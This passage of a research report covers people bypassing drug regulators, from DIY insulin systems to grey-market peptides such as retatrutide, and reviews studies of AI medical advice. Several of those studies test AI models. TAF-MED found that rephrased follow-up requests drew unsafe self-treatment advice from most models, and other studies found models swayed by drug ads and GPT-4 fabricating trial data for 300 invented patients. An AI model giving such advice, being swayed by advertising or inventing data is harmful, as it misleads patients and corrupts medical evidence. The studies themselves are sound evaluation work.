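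Lewis was a co-author of the trial. Its 44 participants were too few to rule out rare accidents. If the true risk of a severe episode had been 6% per person over the 24 weeks, the trial would still have had a 1-in-15 chance of seeing none. It also did not compare the system with commercial automated ones. *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”* (Wilkinson and de Bock, 2023) reports that another trial, of 20 people, found results similar to those of commercial systems.

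Tidepool, a non-profit, then sought FDA clearance for Loop's code. MedTech Dive reports that charities contributed $6 million and that the review took 767 days. The FDA cleared Tidepool Loop in January 2023 for people aged six and over (American College of Physicians' *FDA clears marketing of mobile app for automated insulin dosing* (2023)). In 2024 it cleared twiist, a commercial system that uses Tidepool's software.

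### Homemade medicines

Nobody knows how well homemade medicines work. The best-known advocate of making them is Michael Laufer, a mathematics teacher who leads the Four Thieves Vinegar Collective, a self-described anarchist group. In 2016 he published plans for a homemade version of the EpiPen, which people with severe allergies carry for emergencies. A year later, he was not tracking who had used the plans and could not give an example of anyone who had, according to Scientific American's *An Anarchist Is Teaching Patients to Make Their Own Medications*.

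The group gives away information and avoids selling products. Patricia Zettler, a former FDA lawyer, told the magazine that this leaves the agency little reason to intervene. The lack of reported deaths is weak evidence of safety, because there may have been very few users. A homemade emergency injector is also hard to test safely, since its owner learns whether it works only during an allergic reaction.

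Laufer argues that withholding a lifesaving medicine amounts to murder, but there is little information about whether his plans have saved anyone. In Collins's *DIY Drugs*, Anna Wexler, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, says there are no good data on how common do-it-yourself medicine is.

### What the successes had in common

Four things might explain why some of these efforts went better than others.

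| Case | Already proven elsewhere | Users could measure the effect | Community pooled results | Doctors took part | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dextran | No | No | Informally | Sometimes | Almost certainly no benefit |
| Compound Q | No | Only by unreliable signs | Yes | Yes | Severe brain reactions, no proven benefit |
| Copied ddC | Still in trials | Poorly | Informally | Often | Mixed, with unreliable doses |
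| Hepatitis C generics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 90% cured |
| Insulin systems | Insulin yes, software no | Yes, all day | Yes | Few at first | Better blood sugar |
| Homemade medicines | Some ingredients | Rarely | No | Unclear | Unknown |

Doctors' involvement does not explain the difference, since doctors ran the Compound Q trial and cancer specialists were keen on bone marrow transplants for breast cancer. Pooling results helps people find out sooner whether a treatment works, but it does not make the treatment effective.

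Hepatitis C drugs had already been proven, so patients mainly had to find an honest supplier and take the right course. The insulin software had not been proven, but its users could see within hours whether it was working and switch it off if it wasn't. Compound Q's volunteers also had measurements, which looked excellent while Belew was losing his ability to think. A measurement protects users only if it closely tracks what matters to them and changes early enough for them to act.

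This explanation is plausible but not established, since it is based on only six cases, all chosen because somebody wrote about them. Still, it suggests that newly invented drugs are a poor choice for self-treatment, particularly when harm may take years to appear.

An LLM can explain trials and blood tests to a patient who has no club. But clubs also tested samples and compared results, which a patient who relies only on a chatbot may not do.

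### Whether patients should decide for themselves

Van Nostrand argues that refusing to experiment can be riskier than experimenting. Lewis told her that all the risk had been in accepting the status quo. Years of conventional and alternative medicine had not solved Van Nostrand's own health problems, and an insurer refused to pay for tirzepatide. She bought retatrutide, an experimental weight-loss drug, on the grey market, from sellers who may not lawfully supply it for that use. The people she interviewed mostly chose treatments whose effects they could measure and whose likely side effects were obvious and reversible.

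Jeffrey Singer, a doctor at the libertarian Cato Institute, argues more broadly that adults have a fundamental right to medicate themselves, and that the FDA's control over approvals and prescriptions delays useful drugs and drives people to underground sellers. He accepts that those sellers are dangerous, and would rather let people buy legally manufactured drugs without a prescription.

This combines a claim about rights with a claim about results. Somebody who believes in the right to take risks may accept that many people will use it badly. The claim about results needs evidence on everyone who tried a treatment, not only the successes. Laetrile also had many satisfied users. Van Nostrand drew on a few dozen interviews, mostly with people from her extended social network. If a treatment seriously injured one user in 50, there would be a better-than-even chance that none of 30 interviewees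 had been injured. She could not have interviewed anyone who had died. She also acknowledges that her interviewees mostly ignored risks that were very small or far in the future.

Gatekeepers' mistakes are hard to count for a similar reason. A patient who dies waiting for a drug is recorded as having died of the disease. The cases of fluconazole and the hepatitis C generics show that patients can be right to go ahead when good evidence exists and the obstacle is slow approval or price, but they don't show that patients are right to do so when nobody has the evidence yet.

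Self-treatment can also harm other patients. Jere Goyan, a former FDA commissioner, told Time in 1989 that if people took drugs "willy-nilly", researchers would lose information, which would harm future patients. Delaney objected that this meant asking people to die while the tests went on. *Ethics of Clinical Science in a Public Health Emergency* makes a similar objection to the parallel track, which still withheld experimental drugs from patients eligible for a trial. The hepatitis C and insulin groups avoided much of this conflict by publishing their results, which Laufer's group could not do because it had not collected any.

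## Market counts and surveys: unapproved peptides and the buyers who ask AI

Injectable peptides are probably the largest current case of people getting drugs without a gatekeeper's consent. The most popular is retatrutide, a weekly weight-loss injection that the drug company Eli Lilly is still testing. No regulator has approved it, and in the United States only participants in clinical trials can lawfully get it. But dozens of websites sell vials that supposedly contain it, for as much as $600 (Reed 2026, *Unapproved obesity drug spawns a black market frenzy*).

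Unlike Laetrile, retatrutide works. It acts on three hormone receptors, whereas tirzepatide acts on two and semaglutide on one. In June 2023 Lilly announced that, in a trial of 338 overweight adults, those on the highest dose lost an average of 24% of their weight in 48 weeks. Within months, hundreds of merchants were offering the drug to Americans, according to *The “Miracle Drug” and the Peptide Craze Breaking the FDA* (Whoriskey, 2026), a report for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. Lilly plans to apply for approval in early 2027, so people who wait for the official product will get it at least four years after the trial results were announced.

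The evidence for many other peptides is much weaker. BPC-157, which influencers recommend for injured muscles and gut problems, has been popular for years because of studies in mice.

### How the peptides reach buyers

Most online sellers label the product as being for research, while influencers who work with them tell their followers how and why to inject it. Whoriskey describes hundreds of TikTok and Instagram posts that praise retatrutide, many with links to a supplier. Some posts use nicknames for the drug that the platforms' filters miss. Braden Peters, an influencer with nearly two million followers on the two platforms, has injected himself on video and named the company he buys from, though it is unclear whether the company pays him.

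This arrangement lets a seller keep medical claims off its own website, but the FDA does not rely on the label alone. In March 2026 it told one company that, despite the label, the company's website showed the products were for people. The Justice Department had used similar reasoning to prosecute the owners of a New Jersey peptide company in 2019. Gerard Olson of LegitScript, a firm that checks whether online merchants operate legally, told Whoriskey that very few of these companies sell to researchers. But prosecutions are rare, and most retatrutide sellers that received a warning letter stayed in business.

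Many of the peptides come from China. GZERO Media's *How China is supplying America's “biohacking” craze* explains that China is the largest producer of the basic chemicals used in drug ingredients, so its factories can make peptides cheaply. Some Americans find factories through Reddit or Discord and order directly. Hindustan Times' *Chinese Makers of Fentanyl Ingredients Now Sell Bootleg Peptides to Americans* (2026) reports that companies that make ingredients for illegal fentanyl, the opioid behind most US overdose deaths, have moved into peptides.

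Drugs bought from an established manufacturer may still come from a factory that no one has inspected. *Chinese drug manufacturer with CCP ties imported illegal GLP-1 into the US* (Cathell, 2026) describes an inspection in which investigators found that a company's semaglutide came from an unnamed laboratory not registered with the FDA.

Other buyers get retatrutide from a clinic. Robbins (2026), in *Black market for unapproved weight-loss drug thrives in Georgia*, found medical spas and wellness clinics openly promoting and dispensing copies, and state regulators had not stopped them. Lilly has sued several medical spas and at least one compounding pharmacy, and has reported thousands of other sellers to the authorities. It has also asked card companies and social media platforms to cut them off. Reed writes that Lilly's efforts have had little effect so far.

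A pharmacy cannot lawfully compound retatrutide. Under section 503A, it can use an ingredient only if the ingredient is part of an approved drug, has an official quality standard or is on an FDA list, and retatrutide meets none of these conditions. If the FDA approved retatrutide and Lilly then ran short of it, pharmacies might be able to copy it, as they did with semaglutide. Lilly wants the FDA to classify retatrutide as a biologic, a category that mostly covers drugs such as proteins and vaccines. That would bar pharmacies from compounding it even in a shortage and give Lilly 12 years without competition from copies. Courts have disagreed about the classification and sent the question back to the FDA, and Lilly has appealed.

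### How large the market is

Nobody has counted the people who inject unapproved peptides, so estimates of the market rely on indirect measures. US imports of hormones and peptides from China rose to $328 million in the first nine months of 2025, from $164 million a year earlier, according to customs records cited by GZERO Media. The Chinese business outlet Caixin (2026), citing the US International Trade Commission, reports $656 million for all of 2025, nearly three times the 2024 total.

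The two sources' figures for 2024 match closely, since $164 million in nine months is equivalent to about $219 million in a year, which is a third of $656 million. For 2025, the figures imply that the United States imported as much in the last three months as in the previous nine. Imports may have grown that fast, or the two figures may cover slightly different products.

These figures include hormones and ingredients for lawful medicines, and they miss parcels whose senders lied about the contents, so they do not measure the grey market. Lawful compounding is unlikely to explain the whole increase, since the semaglutide shortage was over for most of 2025, but ingredients for compounders who carried on would appear in the same records. GZERO Media also puts the peptide market at $141 billion, but that figure is even less useful here because it includes approved drugs such as Ozempic.

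The trade is growing outside the United States too. New Zealand had more suspected peptide parcels at its border in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to SunLive's *Suspected peptide parcels soar at the border* (2026). Some of that increase may have come from officers searching more thoroughly.

The best evidence on the number of users comes from Reddit. *Self-Reported Side Effects Among Reddit Users Taking Unapproved Retatrutide* (Sehgal, Tronieri and colleagues, 2026) examined posts and comments up to December 2025 from forums about retatrutide, other peptides and weight loss. It used an LLM to identify people who reported taking retatrutide, and found 13,589 current users. Some of them may have been lying or using more than one account, and others may have been injecting something else without knowing it. But most people who take a drug never post about it, so the true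 number of users is probably much higher.

An analysis of millions of US health records found that more than 1,000 people had told doctors since 2020 that they had used BPC-157, according to *People Say These Peptides Hurt Them* (Maxmen, 2026), a KFF Health News investigation. This count is also a minimum, because it leaves out people who did not tell a doctor or whose doctor did not write it down.

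### What is in the vials

People who buy retatrutide online face risks from the drug itself and from badly made products. Finnrick, a company that tests peptides for buyers, had tested 2,759 samples of retatrutide by May 2026. According to Whoriskey, Finnrick rated 71 of the 179 vendors on its website, or about 40%, as "poor", "bad" or "fraud".

The share of bad vials could differ from 40%, because Finnrick rates vendors and a few large ones may account for most sales. The samples also weren't randomly selected. People may send in vials they already suspect, making the market look worse than it is, while vendors who expect a good result may encourage testing, making it look better. A vial can also contain the right amount of the right drug and still carry bacteria.

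Even so, the results suggest that these products vary far more in quality than pharmacy drugs do. The AIDS buyers' clubs had the same problem with copied ddC, and they also tested their products. Finnrick tests on a larger scale and publishes its ratings, which help careful buyers avoid the worst vendors. The ratings are less useful to people who buy retatrutide at a clinic, because they may never learn which vendor supplied it.

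### Reports of harm

The FDA received 10 reports of harm linked to retatrutide in 2025, four of which involved a hospital stay. It received another 26 in the first five months of 2026, including 11 in which people went to hospital and three that described life-threatening reactions. The monthly rate rose about sixfold, and Whoriskey, who compiled these numbers, treats the rise as a warning sign. The risk to each user may not have changed, however, because the number of users was also growing fast and the drug was getting more publicity.

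Official reports miss most of what users experience. Sehgal and colleagues found 7,823 Reddit users who described at least one symptom while taking retatrutide, or almost 800 for every report about the drug that the FDA received in 2025. Most of these symptoms were probably too mild to report, and some users live in other countries. But anonymous websites selling the drug are also unlikely to pass complaints on to the FDA, as pharmaceutical companies are required to do.

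The symptoms also differed from those in Lilly's Phase 2 trial, where stomach and bowel problems were the most common. Reddit users most often mentioned increased appetite, along with fatigue, extra energy, nausea, food cravings, insomnia and a fast heartbeat. The fast heartbeat is plausible, since retatrutide also raised heart rates in the trial. Increased appetite is unexpected because the drug suppresses appetite. Some of these users may have been between doses or have just switched from another drug, and others may have bought vials containing little or no retatrutide.

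The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show that retatrutide caused any of these symptoms. Sehgal and colleagues present the results only as leads for further research. Members of the same team also conducted a separate study of approved GLP-1 drugs. Discussing that study in Penn Engineering's *Penn Researchers Use AI to Surface Unreported GLP-1 Side Effects*, one of them notes that social media is "not necessarily representative" of patients.

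In October 2026, CBS News' *Two deaths were reported to the FDA* described reports to the agency of two people dying after taking products sold as retatrutide. Nobody has verified that the products caused the deaths. People with severe obesity have a higher risk of dying from heart disease whatever they take, so a few deaths among many thousands of users would not be surprising even if the drug were safe.

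Individual accounts have the same limitation, although they can point to harms that nobody was looking for. Maxmen reports that Dylan Meetze began using a BPC-157 nasal spray after hearing about the peptide on a popular podcast. By the third day he felt as if he were underwater. He stopped, but says he had fatigue, anxiety and muscle twitches for months. Reddit users have described similar reactions to the peptide. Without a trial, it is hard to tell whether the drug, a contaminant or an unrelated illness caused the symptoms.

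Retatrutide users can weigh themselves, so they will probably notice if they have bought a fake. They have no similar way to detect harm that develops slowly, such as heart damage. Lilly's trials will supply much of the missing safety data on retatrutide, but no company appears to be running trials of that size for BPC-157.

### How many buyers ask AI

An approved injection comes with instructions and a pharmacist who can explain them. Grey-market peptides usually come with neither, and often as a powder that the buyer has to mix. In a survey of 1,000 US peptide users, 75.5% had asked ChatGPT or another AI tool for dosing or mixing instructions, according to Chain Drug Review's *Buying outside the pharmacy*.

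The figure comes from a press release by Sunlight, a telehealth company that sells weight-management care. Sunlight competes with grey-market sellers and benefits if people think buying from them is dangerous. Sunlight does not explain in the release how it found its respondents. If it recruited them online, they were probably more likely than other users to have tried a chatbot.

About 62% of respondents had bought peptides from a doctor or another licensed provider, 30% from a compounding pharmacy and 30% from an online retailer or research-chemical website. Some used several sources. Among those who had told their doctor about their peptide use, 78.8% had also asked AI about dosing. Many people, then, seem to use AI in addition to medical care rather than in place of it.

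Sunlight's main finding was that 45% of people who had bought from sellers on Telegram, WhatsApp or social media had gone to an emergency room or urgent care clinic because of a reaction, compared with 16% of all respondents. The 16% includes those buyers, so the gap between them and everyone else is larger than the release suggests. They made up 145 of the 1,000 respondents, and about 65 of them had sought such care. Of the other 855 respondents, about 95 had done so, or 11%.

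However, the 16% figure is hard to believe. More than one in ten US adults now take a GLP-1 drug, and if 16% of them had needed urgent care for a reaction, that would be over four million people. Sunlight's respondents were probably unusual, or some of them misunderstood the question. People who buy from strangers on Telegram may also take more risks in general, such as using several peptides at once, so the survey cannot show that the source of the drug caused the injuries.

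The survey also cannot show whether the chatbots did any harm, because it did not establish whether their answers were correct or whether people followed them. Depending on its accuracy, an answer could prevent or cause a mistake like that of the patients who injected ten times the intended volume of a compounded weight-loss drug. Sunlight's medical adviser, Angela Tran, says that emergency doctors are often dealing with contamination rather than a dosing error. If so, much of the danger would remain even if the dosing advice were perfect.

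In January 2026, OpenAI said that more than 40 million people asked ChatGPT about health every day. The company was launching a health product that month, so it had a reason to publicize a large number. The total includes people who asked about matters such as insurance, and OpenAI did not say how many asked about unapproved drugs.

### Did AI create this market?

These figures show that people who take peptides use AI, but not that AI caused the market. The market's history suggests other causes. Lilly's trial results created the demand for retatrutide, Chinese factories could make it cheaply, and influencers told millions of people about it. Buyers also had plenty of free advice. One user, whom Whoriskey quotes from an article in STAT News, learned from strangers on Reddit how to recognize counterfeit supplies. If every chatbot had refused to discuss peptides, most of these buyers could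 probably have found what they needed on a forum or in a video.

Social media had already made it very easy to get knowledge and reach buyers, so AI had little left to make easier. AI could still draw in people who would never join a peptide forum but would ask a chatbot privately. A survey of current users cannot show how many such people there are. Researchers would have to ask users what they would have done without AI, or compare similar people with and without access to it.

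AI may do more for sellers than for buyers. Medvi, for example, has sold weight-loss drugs online with almost no staff.

### The government opens the gate

In July 2026, an FDA advisory committee considered whether pharmacies should be allowed to compound seven unapproved peptides. The agency's scientists recommended against all seven, but the committee supported six, as Steinzor (2026) reports in *5 Things to Know About HHS's Interim Peptide Compounding Policy*. The Partnership for Safe Medicines has asked the FDA to disregard the vote. It argues that the government broke federal law when it reconstituted the committee, and that some new members appear to have conflicts of interest.

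In October, Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, issued its *Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances* (2026), which says it does not intend to act against licensed pharmacies or doctors who compound BPC-157, epitalon, KPV, MOTS-c, Semax or TB-500. The FDA would normally have to go through a formal rulemaking before adding the peptides to its list of permitted ingredients, but HHS did not wait for that. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who says he has used peptides, signed the notice. *RFK Jr Opens the Floodgates on Experimental Peptides, Alarming Scientists* (Dupré, 2026) cites Associated Press sources who said that FDA scientists had no say in the decision.

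Pharmacies must have a prescription for each patient, use traceable ingredients, test the quality of their products and report safety problems. HHS presents this as a way to confront the black market, and says it has not approved the peptides or found them safe and effective.

The notice justifies the policy partly by the "significant interest" in these peptides and the lack of approved products. Laetrile, an ineffective cancer treatment, would have met that standard in the 1970s. The argument about the black market is better, because if people are going to inject BPC-157 anyway, a pharmacy that tests its ingredients is a safer supplier than an anonymous website. The pharmacy's safety reports could also show which reactions are common.

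If most of the pharmacies' customers would otherwise have bought from the grey market, the policy will mean that fewer people inject contaminated products. But if it mainly persuades new people to try peptides, more people will take drugs that may do nothing or cause harm. As with stool transfers, companies will also have less reason to pay for trials. NPR's *Trump administration will allow pharmacies to make popular peptides* (2026) suggests that small pharmacies may be unable to meet the demand, so grey-market sellers would keep many of their customers. They will also keep the trade in retatrutide, which is not one of the six.

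The policy is hard to classify as evasion, avoidance or deregulation because a senior official has consented, but the law has not changed, and a later government could start enforcing it again. The FDA similarly held back from acting against stem-cell clinics, and many businesses used the time to start selling. The telehealth company Hims & Hers and compounding pharmacies could profit from the peptide policy. Hims & Hers and a group representing the pharmacies both met White House reviewers in the week before HHS filed the notice, as did a consumer group, the Center for Science in the Public Interest.

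HHS calls the policy both draft and interim. It accepted comments until mid-November and can withdraw the policy if a safety problem appears, but it has given no end date, as NCPA's *FDA grants enforcement discretion to compounding six peptides* (2026) notes. The advisory committee is due to consider five more peptides in February 2027.

Much of the supervision now falls to the states, some of which may not relax their own rules. Law360's *Peptide Sales Put State Pharmacy Enforcement In Focus* questions whether state regulators have the capacity to police the market. Massachusetts did not stop the New England Compounding Center in time. State boards will have to check whether each compounding pharmacy tests its peptides and reports adverse reactions.

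## Controlled tests of what AI adds

Many people who inject unapproved peptides ask chatbots about them, but surveys cannot show whether the answers make any difference. Researchers have studied this more directly by giving fixed tasks to AI models, or to people using them, and scoring the results. Few of these tests were designed to study circumvention. Most came from doctors worried about bad medical advice or biosecurity researchers worried about dangerous viruses, so they bear on drug regulation only indirectly.

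### Advice in place of a prescriber

Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, tested how readily AI models tell people who want to treat a serious illness without a doctor which drug to take, how much to take and where to get it. They wrote 500 fictional conversations in which a user describes a serious condition, such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, says they plan to treat it alone and asks about medication. The user then pursues the same aim in different terms in two more messages. The researchers ran all 500 on eight models, for a total of 4,000 conversations.

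An answer counted as unsafe if it recommended or confirmed a drug, gave a dose, proposed an alternative treatment or helped the user obtain one. It still counted as unsafe if it included a warning. Of first answers, 26.4% were unsafe, but 71.6% of conversations contained at least one unsafe answer.

| Model | First answer unsafe | Any answer unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 49.0% |
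| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24.8% | 86.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 97.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were almost level on the first answer but about 15 percentage points apart by the end, so a test that stopped after one question would have missed most of the gap.

Another model, GPT-4o, scored the conversations. Two doctors checked 400 of them and found slightly more unsafe ones than GPT-4o had, so lenient or harsh scoring does not explain the result. The test conditions are a bigger concern, because Jamil and Schmitt used the models without the instructions that companies add to their consumer products, and switched off tools and, where they could, extended reasoning. An earlier run with less uniform settings had given several models different scores, Grok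 4.3 in particular, so the ranking is less reliable than the general pattern, which held for every model. By late 2026, the leading companies had replaced the models in the table with newer ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than a year old.

Knowing which drug to take is not always enough to get it. In the United States, a person who knows the right antibiotic still needs a prescription to buy it from a pharmacy. Elsewhere, the pharmacy may not ask for one. Jamil and Schmitt cite a review of 162 studies in 52 countries, which estimated that pharmacies supplied antibiotics without a prescription in 63% of the encounters researchers assessed.

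### How good the advice is

Before TAF-MED, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) studied more ordinary requests in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*. They put 222 common questions about primary care to four chatbots in late 2024. Doctors then judged the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one, and considered an answer unsafe if it could harm a patient who acted on it. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.5% for GPT-4o. Some answers suggested giving water to young babies, which can kill them. The most common fault was not asking the patient for more information before answering.

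Only one doctor judged each answer, and no doctors answered the same questions for comparison. Draelos and colleagues think doctors give unsafe answers much less than 5% of the time, because doctors know the patient and can read the medical record, but acknowledge that nobody has measured the rate.

The chatbots in that study are now about two years old. More recent results come from NOHARM, a test that researchers at Stanford, Harvard's hospitals and the University of California, San Francisco built around 100 clinical cases. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, report that the share of answers that could cause severe harm ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick, which they call a real and significant threat to public health. But in an earlier version of the study, from December 2025, the researchers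 also gave cases to generalist doctors, and the best models scored better on safety. A patient who asks one of the best models instead of a generalist may be no worse off, at least when someone has already written up the case properly.

Advertising can also change which drug a chatbot recommends. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test in which researchers gave 12 models 33 cases written by doctors, with and without a clearly labelled advertisement for a drug. The advertisement raised the share of answers that chose that drug from 35% to 47.6%. Human prescribers also respond to marketing, but a company that advertises through a chatbot could reach patients whom no doctor is advising.

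### Different advice for doctors and patients

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these audits. The researchers asked 41 models about 19 mental-health cases, and wrote each case in the voice of a clinician, a relative and the patient. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to systems from mid-2026 such as Claude Fable 5, so the newest were only a few months behind the best models available at the end of the year. Because experts often disagree about treatment, the researchers recorded what the models recommended and did not mark answers right or wrong.

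The models gave clinicians and patients different answers. Lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant, is the only drug the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked simply what they would recommend, the models included the drug in 92% of answers to clinicians and 18% of answers to patients. Answers to clinicians were also much more likely to include a dose. The models advised patients and relatives to consult a professional 95% of the time, and clinicians 66% of the time.

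Part of this difference may come from how the cases were written. The clinician's version always named the disorder, but the patient's version named it in only seven of 17 cases and described symptoms in the rest. A model may have left out lisdexamfetamine because the diagnosis was unclear. Even if models do withhold information from patients, the protection is weak because a model usually can't verify who is asking, whereas a pharmacist who doubts a prescription can look up the prescriber's licence.

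The audit also gives some reassurance. Benzodiazepines, sedatives that can cause dependence, came up in 541 answers about anxiety. All but two of those answers warned about dependence, set a time limit or said the drugs should not be the first choice. The two exceptions came from older models.

### Unsafe advice and useful help

These studies define "unsafe" differently. Draelos and colleagues call an answer unsafe if it could injure someone who followed it, while Jamil and Schmitt call it unsafe if it advances a risky plan, even if the medical content is correct. TAF-MED counts an answer as a failure if it tells a user with an abscess the right antibiotic and dose. That answer could also be the most helpful one available to a user who cannot get to a dentist, though an abscess with facial swelling often needs more than tablets.

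An AI answer helps someone circumvent regulation only if it is correct, usable, and better than what the person could have found without AI. This improvement over what they could have found is called uplift, and an audit of answers cannot measure it. If a chatbot tells 72% of users which drug to take, and a search engine would have told 70% of the same users, the uplift is two percentage points. None of the audits above included a comparison group using a search engine.

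The two measures can also diverge in the other direction. A model that never gives dangerous medical advice could still write a convincing consent form for an unlicensed clinic or a product page for an unapproved drug. Neither document would count as unsafe in a test of medical answers, because the text contains no bad advice.

The audits also do not show how many people come to harm. In one experiment, reviewers judged only 31% of ChatGPT's 94 answers correct. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the field, notes that the experiment did not measure how often anyone was actually misdiagnosed or treated late. Researchers would have to follow real users to learn that.

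### Why people did worse than the models they used

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring uplift. They recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each of them up to two of ten invented medical situations, with symptoms, medical history and some irrelevant detail. Participants had to name the possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the last group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

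The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the full text of each situation. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. People without a chatbot did better than those using one, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone were right about what to do next in 56.3% of cases. People were right in about 43%, with no significant difference between those who used a chatbot and those who did not.

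In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out details the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations. Participants then had to recognize the right suggestion among an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct, and their final lists were hardly more accurate. The success rate fell from 95% to roughly 70% because of what participants told the model, and then by about half because of what they did with the reply.

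Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Doctors deal with the first of these problems by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Most medical tests of AI skip the questioning and give the model a complete, tidy case. Bean and colleagues also repeated their test with a second AI model playing the patient in place of the human participants. These simulated patients did much better than the real people, and their results did not reliably predict which situations real people would find hard.

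A model that interviews the patient could recover much of the lost information. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a trial in which doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six. With no such stops in 98 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group. Someone avoiding prescribers would also have no doctor watching the conversation.

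AI also seems to add more for people whose training has given them some of the necessary knowledge than for people with almost none. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 medical students to diagnose cases with or without an LLM. The students with the LLM picked the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. Nobody in the control group correctly diagnosed one of the cases, a rare disease of the blood vessels. The students also worked from prepared cases, so they did not have to decide which symptoms were worth mentioning.

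### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are several generations behind those of late 2026. Better medical knowledge would not have helped their participants much, since the models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full facts. To help participants more, the models would have to ask better questions and give clearer advice. Newer models may well do both, but finding out would require another test with real people.

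Tests without real users have given mixed results. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, ten times each. The models had to classify each patient as needing emergency care, ordinary care or none. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. Newer models were no better overall, though those that reason before answering had improved at identifying cases that patients could manage at home. The study appeared in February 2026, before the GPT-6 models.

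*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, understated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overstated the urgency of 64.8% of cases suitable for home care. Such mistakes matter most for people who use a chatbot to decide whether to see a doctor. In a 2026 poll that *CARE-Bench* also cites, 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, and 41% of those users said this decision was a major reason.

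*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a much larger trial from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, should give a better answer. It compares a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek with an ordinary internet search in a study of 6,360 lay people. Its registry entry lists the trial as completed.

Even that trial concerns people who do not know what is wrong with them, whereas a typical buyer of retatrutide has already chosen the drug. The buyer's remaining questions, such as how to convert a dose from one unit to another, are narrow and contain all the facts the model needs, so neither of the failures that Bean and colleagues found would matter much. Their trial is good evidence that a 2024 chatbot did not help ordinary people diagnose themselves, but it probably understates how much a chatbot can help someone carry out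 a decision they have already made.

### Novices in the laboratory

Some treatments, such as William Halford's herpes vaccine, also require laboratory work. Biosecurity researchers have tested whether AI can give untrained people laboratory skills, because such skills could help someone make a dangerous virus.

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. In the same source, a co-author of the trial that followed explains that nobody knew how much this would help a beginner in the lab.

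*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a controlled test in which the research group Active Site gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that together resemble the steps of a virology project. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The researchers published their plan in advance, and the people who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

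In the AI group, 5.2% of participants (about four people) completed the whole sequence, compared with 6.6% (about five) of those with only the internet. Because so few people finished, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of convincingly showing an effect even if AI had doubled the completion rate.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also reports that the AI group was ahead in 16 of 17 smaller parts of the work, but the same people attempted all of them, so a few talented participants in one group could have produced much of the pattern. Most likely, the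 models of mid-2025 helped novices modestly and did not come close to replacing practical skill.

The result was very different for a range of biology problems that could be solved on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with LLMs did much better than those with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts, despite the safeguards companies had built into the models.

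Together, the two trials support one assumption of the cost model, that AI lowers the cost of knowledge and design much faster than the cost of manufacturing. But neither trial involved making a medicine, and they do not show how large the difference is now. The models in the laboratory trial were well over a year old by the end of 2026, and newer ones may be better at guiding a beginner through a failed experiment.

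### Fabricated trial data

Dishonest researchers were inventing trial results long before LLMs. In 2023 the Italian eye surgeons Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare showed in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that GPT-4, with its data-analysis tool, could do the tedious work of making up the data. They asked it for data comparing two kinds of corneal transplant and specified which should give better results. It produced records for 300 non-existent patients that supported that conclusion. A real trial had found that the two operations gave similar results for up to two years.

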